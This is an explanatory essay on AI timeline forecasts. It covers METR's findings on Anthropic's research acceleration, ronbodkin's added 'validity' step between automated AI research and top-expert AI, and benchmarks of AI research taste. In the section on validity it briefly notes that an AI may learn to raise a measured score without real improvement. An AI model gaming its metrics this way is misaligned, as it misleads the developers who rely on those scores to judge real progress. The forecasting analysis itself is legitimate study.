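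The uplift method came closest to what METR later measured, but it used the speed of programmers, which the shared equations still had to convert into overall progress. A method that bypassed those equations would have been a better safeguard. The trend in Anthropic's index scores was one candidate, and part of it was public before METR's assessment. Mowshowitz points to two system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes with new models, which had put the acceleration at about 1.7 and at 1.5 or more.

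The November methods have a similar weakness, since their dates also lie close together and most of the methods depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's figures about itself. The extrapolation of research taste is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so some agreement with the filtered model is to be expected. If Anthropic's acceleration comes more from computing power than METR assumed, or if the index overstates it, most of the dates will be too early.

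Data from other companies would test the part that these methods share, and so far such data suggest less acceleration. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons inferred from the capability index. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap in level does not by itself mean slower progress, but OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind recently caught up in public benchmarks, although its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than like Anthropic's. That would be hard to explain if AI assistance were already the main factor in which company leads, unless DeepMind has stronger internal models than outsiders know.

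## Is a step missing between automated AI research and general expertise? November 2026

In their November update, the AI Futures forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. That would require AI to match the best human researchers at AI research, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone, and then match top experts in nearly every other field, all within about 13 months. METR's assessment of Anthropic, the main reason for the update, covered only AI research. Critics soon asked whether getting from SAR to TED-AI involves a step missing from the forecasters' model.

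Under AI Futures Project's definition, a TED-AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The forecasters call their model's translation from AI research ability to general ability "very rough".

Few other forecasts extend to TED-AI. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa says his simpler model forecasts when SAR arrives, not what follows. Four of the simple extrapolations in the November update also stop at SAR. Davidson's toy model continues to superintelligence, but only if software alone can drive a runaway acceleration. The agreement between methods therefore provides little evidence about the date of TED-AI, which rests mostly on the roughest part of one model.

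The forecasters expect the time between SAR and TED-AI to be short. If SAR has a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 35% chance of TED-AI by then means that TED-AI also arrives by that date in 47% of the cases where SAR does. With a 65% chance of TED-AI, the share rises to 87%.

### What evidence about AI research can show

Tadepalli argues that people with long timelines mostly doubt that automated AI research will lead to general expertise. Many of them accept that AI may automate AI research, but expect AI to run short of things that research inside an AI company can't supply, such as data from other fields. METR's findings give them no reason to drop that expectation. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to argue for it.

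His point is easiest to see in the formula for a chain of probabilities:

$$P(\text{TED-AI by 2028}) = P(\text{SAR by 2028}) \times P(\text{TED-AI by 2028} \mid \text{SAR by 2028})$$

Suppose METR's findings raise the chance of SAR from 20% to 70%. Someone who thinks SAR has a 60% chance of leading to TED-AI in time should raise their TED-AI forecast from 12% to 42%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% should go from 2% to 7%. Both forecasts rise 3.5-fold, so the evidence matters to the sceptic too, but the forecasts still differ by a factor of six.

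In the AI Futures Model, though, the two probabilities are linked. In 17% of Lifland's simulations in December 2025, each doubling of research speed after full automation took less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Among the simulations that reached the Superhuman Coder in 2027, the share was 35%. A fast takeoff is therefore more likely in the model when automation comes early, partly because some parameters affect both and partly because the forecasters specified a correlation between progress in coding and in research taste. Kokotajlo was not sure this was right. He thought takeoff might be extremely fast if automation came late, because companies would have accumulated so much computing power by then.

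Even if the correlation is right, it concerns the speed of AI research, while Tadepalli doubts how much that research helps elsewhere. He separately argues that extra computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's acceleration, which also weakens the evidence for an early SAR. If METR's findings should raise the chance of SAR only to 45%, the two forecasts for TED-AI become 27% and 4.5%.

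### Adding a step that is hard to supervise

On 18 November, ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, put a candidate for the missing step into a model derived from the AI Futures one. Researchers first run small experiments, and their judgement determines how good the results are. They then run the best result at full scale, where only part of the gain survives. ronbodkin calls that part transfer. Finally, the gain on the company's measurements has to become real value, such as a better or more innovative model, and validity is how well it does so. In simplified form,

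$$\text{real gain} = \text{small-scale gain} \times \text{transfer} \times \text{validity}$$

Developers can train AI to improve transfer, because a full-scale run soon shows whether a small-scale result still holds. Validity is much harder to supervise, because real value is difficult to measure, an AI may learn to raise the score without improving anything else, and the decisive tests happen in actual use.

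In the AI Futures Model, research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin used the same rate for transfer but a rate of 0.5 for validity, which results in TED-AI arriving in February 2029. If the rate for validity is also 3, TED-AI arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures median of July 2027.

Adding the step by itself therefore made almost no difference. The one-month gap between the June and July dates could easily come from other changes. For example, ronbodkin also modelled how researchers divide their time between implementing experiments, judging them and overseeing AI agents. The entire 20-month delay comes from changing 3 to 0.5.

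The structure still matters. Leaving validity out has the same effect as assuming that it improves as fast as everything else, which amounts to choosing 3. Users of the original model can't change that assumption on its own, because lowering the rate for research taste slows every kind of research judgement at once. The new structure makes the unstated assumption an explicit number that people can dispute.

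The two results also allow a rough guess at the dates in between. Suppose part of the wait from November 2026 is fixed and the rest is inversely proportional to the rate at which validity improves. A wait of three months plus 12 months divided by that rate fits both of ronbodkin's dates.

| Validity gain per year of 2025-pace progress | TED-AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | June 2027 | ronbodkin |
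| 2 | August 2027 | Rough curve |
| 1 | February 2028 | Rough curve |
| 0.5 | February 2029 | ronbodkin |
| 0.25 | February 2031 | Rough curve |

The date in the bottom row is probably too late, because research keeps speeding up during a longer wait. On this curve, TED-AI arrives before 2028 if the rate is at least slightly above 1. Raising the rate from 0.5 to 1 brings arrival forward by a year, while raising it from 2 to 3 makes little difference.

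ronbodkin measures validity's growth against research progress, so when research goes twice as fast, validity also improves twice as fast. That may be too generous. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating research is not enough for superintelligence, and ronbodkin cites his view that in most fields other than coding the necessary data will come only from using AI throughout the economy. Companies can't make a year of customers' experience pass in a month. If validity depends on such experience, the delay is closer to a fixed stage in series, and faster research does little to shorten it.

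### Evidence on research judgement

No study has measured validity as ronbodkin defines it. Tests of research judgement come closest, but most of them concern AI research. Because a SAR must be able to choose research projects well, these tests are relevant to when SAR arrives as well as to what follows. Even an AI that chooses projects superbly might lack the data it needs to match the best lawyers or biologists.

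The fastest growth is in *TasteVal*'s measure of how efficiently AI chooses experiments. The human experts used 2.3 times as much computing power (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) as the best model, Opus 5.5, needed to reach their score, and their average cost per run was about 30 times as high. Since December 2025 this efficiency has doubled about every three months, or 16-fold a year. The quality of the final result, which *TasteVal* also scores, doubles only every 14.6 months, or 1.8-fold a year. So even on problems that people have already chosen and can score, the speed of improvement depends heavily on the measure.

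Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well AI models choose what to work on. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only the judgements held with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Claude Fable 5 preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for chance.

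With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The gap between Fable 5 and human researchers is therefore probably real, but the evidence that Fable 5 does better than chance is fairly weak.

But a low score need not mean poor judgement. *TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. An AI with better judgement than the researchers would also disagree with them. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Six language models wrote research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and the study compared more than 90,000 of them with what researchers published in 2026. A good idea that nobody published that year would have counted against the models. They matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

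In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar division in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Together, these tests favour a lower rate for validity than for transfer, because AI does best where someone else has chosen the problem and a score shows whether an attempt worked. We can't use the tests to distinguish a rate of 0.5 from a rate of 1 or 2, since none of them measures progress in standard deviations of human ability and only *TasteVal* has tracked progress over several years.

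A better test would have AI and human researchers rank proposals before anyone carries them out, then fund a random selection and compare both rankings with the results. Repeating the test with each generation of models would give a growth rate. With 92 pairs, two models' scores have to differ by about 14 points before the difference clearly exceeds chance, so the test would need more pairs. Checking the proposals' real value could take a year or more, and by then the fast version of the forecast would have come true or failed.

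Software development may be a guide to what automation will do to research. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, which people had expected to cause a huge increase in software. These companies release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects something similar in research, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and humans doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks. One method in the November update extrapolates the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated. If Narayanan is right, that share could reach 100% without AI reaching SAR.

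### Benchmarks and work inside the companies

Naam looks for the same gap in everyday work by comparing forecast time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures. The size of the gap depends on which 80% horizon he uses.

| Source of the longer horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's figure | Ratio to Google's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the capability index, same model | 33 | 41 |
| The *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
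| Inferred for the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The inferred horizon for 1 September is 26.7 hours, so the ratios in the last row imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The first row is the fairest comparison because it uses the same model on both sides, which reduces the gap to roughly a quarter.

Even those figures measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can usually grade them. Real work depends on colleagues, unwritten requirements and large existing codebases. Critics have also objected to Naam that some internal tasks may be impossible as stated, and an 80% threshold is extremely sensitive to such tasks.

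| Impossible tasks | Success needed on the rest | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 89% | 2.2 |
| 15% | 94% | 5 |
| 19% | 99% | 32 |

If 19% of a company's tasks were impossible, that alone would produce a gap about as large as the one Naam found at OpenAI. If more than 20% were impossible, no AI could have an 80% horizon of any length. The same 19% would shorten the 50% horizon only 1.7-fold. This may be why Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which mainly uses 50% horizons, puts the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen work at AI companies at a factor of only 2 or 3.

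The growth rate of the gap between benchmarks and real work is more informative than the gap's size. A constant share of impossible tasks would shorten every model's horizon by the same factor without changing the growth rate, so it can't explain why OpenAI's internal horizon grew so slowly between June and October. If validity improves at a sixth of the rate of other skills, the gap should keep widening, as Naam says it is, but Redwood Research saw no sign of rapid growth. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to resolve the disagreement, particularly if staff began giving AI harder work over the same months. Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, has not published comparable figures.

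A Redwood Research estimate supports part of ronbodkin's premise, because it indicates that AI performance depends heavily on how easily the work can be checked. Redwood puts 50% horizons at about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. It had expected them to be only 4 times as long.

### The case against an extra step

The AI Futures forecasters have never claimed that AI already has every ability it needs. In December 2025 Kokotajlo named two limitations he took seriously: AI learns little from experience once it is in use, and it needs far more data than people do. He thought companies might automate AI research without solving either, because they could update their models regularly and a model might make up for its inefficiency by learning from all its deployed copies. He expected automated researchers to then take the missing step quickly,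 by finding the new methods that human researchers had not.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that critics had spent ten years naming limits to deep learning, and that it had overcome one after another. Lifland was worried about data, but his forecast for the period after the Automated Coder was already faster than the model's.

Until a few months before writing *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel (2026) now argues that automating AI research will compress so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He changed his mind partly because of AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer. That progress is good evidence about the checkable parts of AI research, which is the point ronbodkin cites Patel for,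 but it is weaker evidence about validity, which by definition has no such check.

Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for obstacles that research can remove. An AI that learned as much from ten examples as today's models learn from a million would need far less data from law or medicine, and TED-AI's definition allows three months to collect it. The argument is weaker if learning what works in a field requires acting in it and waiting for the outcome. The argument also assumes that better engineering leads to new kinds of model. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman at AI engineering within a few years and to make experiments much easier, without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Even within AI research, limits on dividing up the work could delay a runaway acceleration after full automation,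 according to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*.

On 27 November, Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a more sceptical forecaster. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation, a broader milestone, is 2040. ronbodkin's extra step can't easily account for a date that late. On the rough curve above, a 2040 date would require validity to improve by less than 0.1 standard deviations per year of progress, a fifth of ronbodkin's slow-case value. Explaining that date probably requires a delay measured in calendar time, like Reed's wait for the rest of the economy to start using AI.
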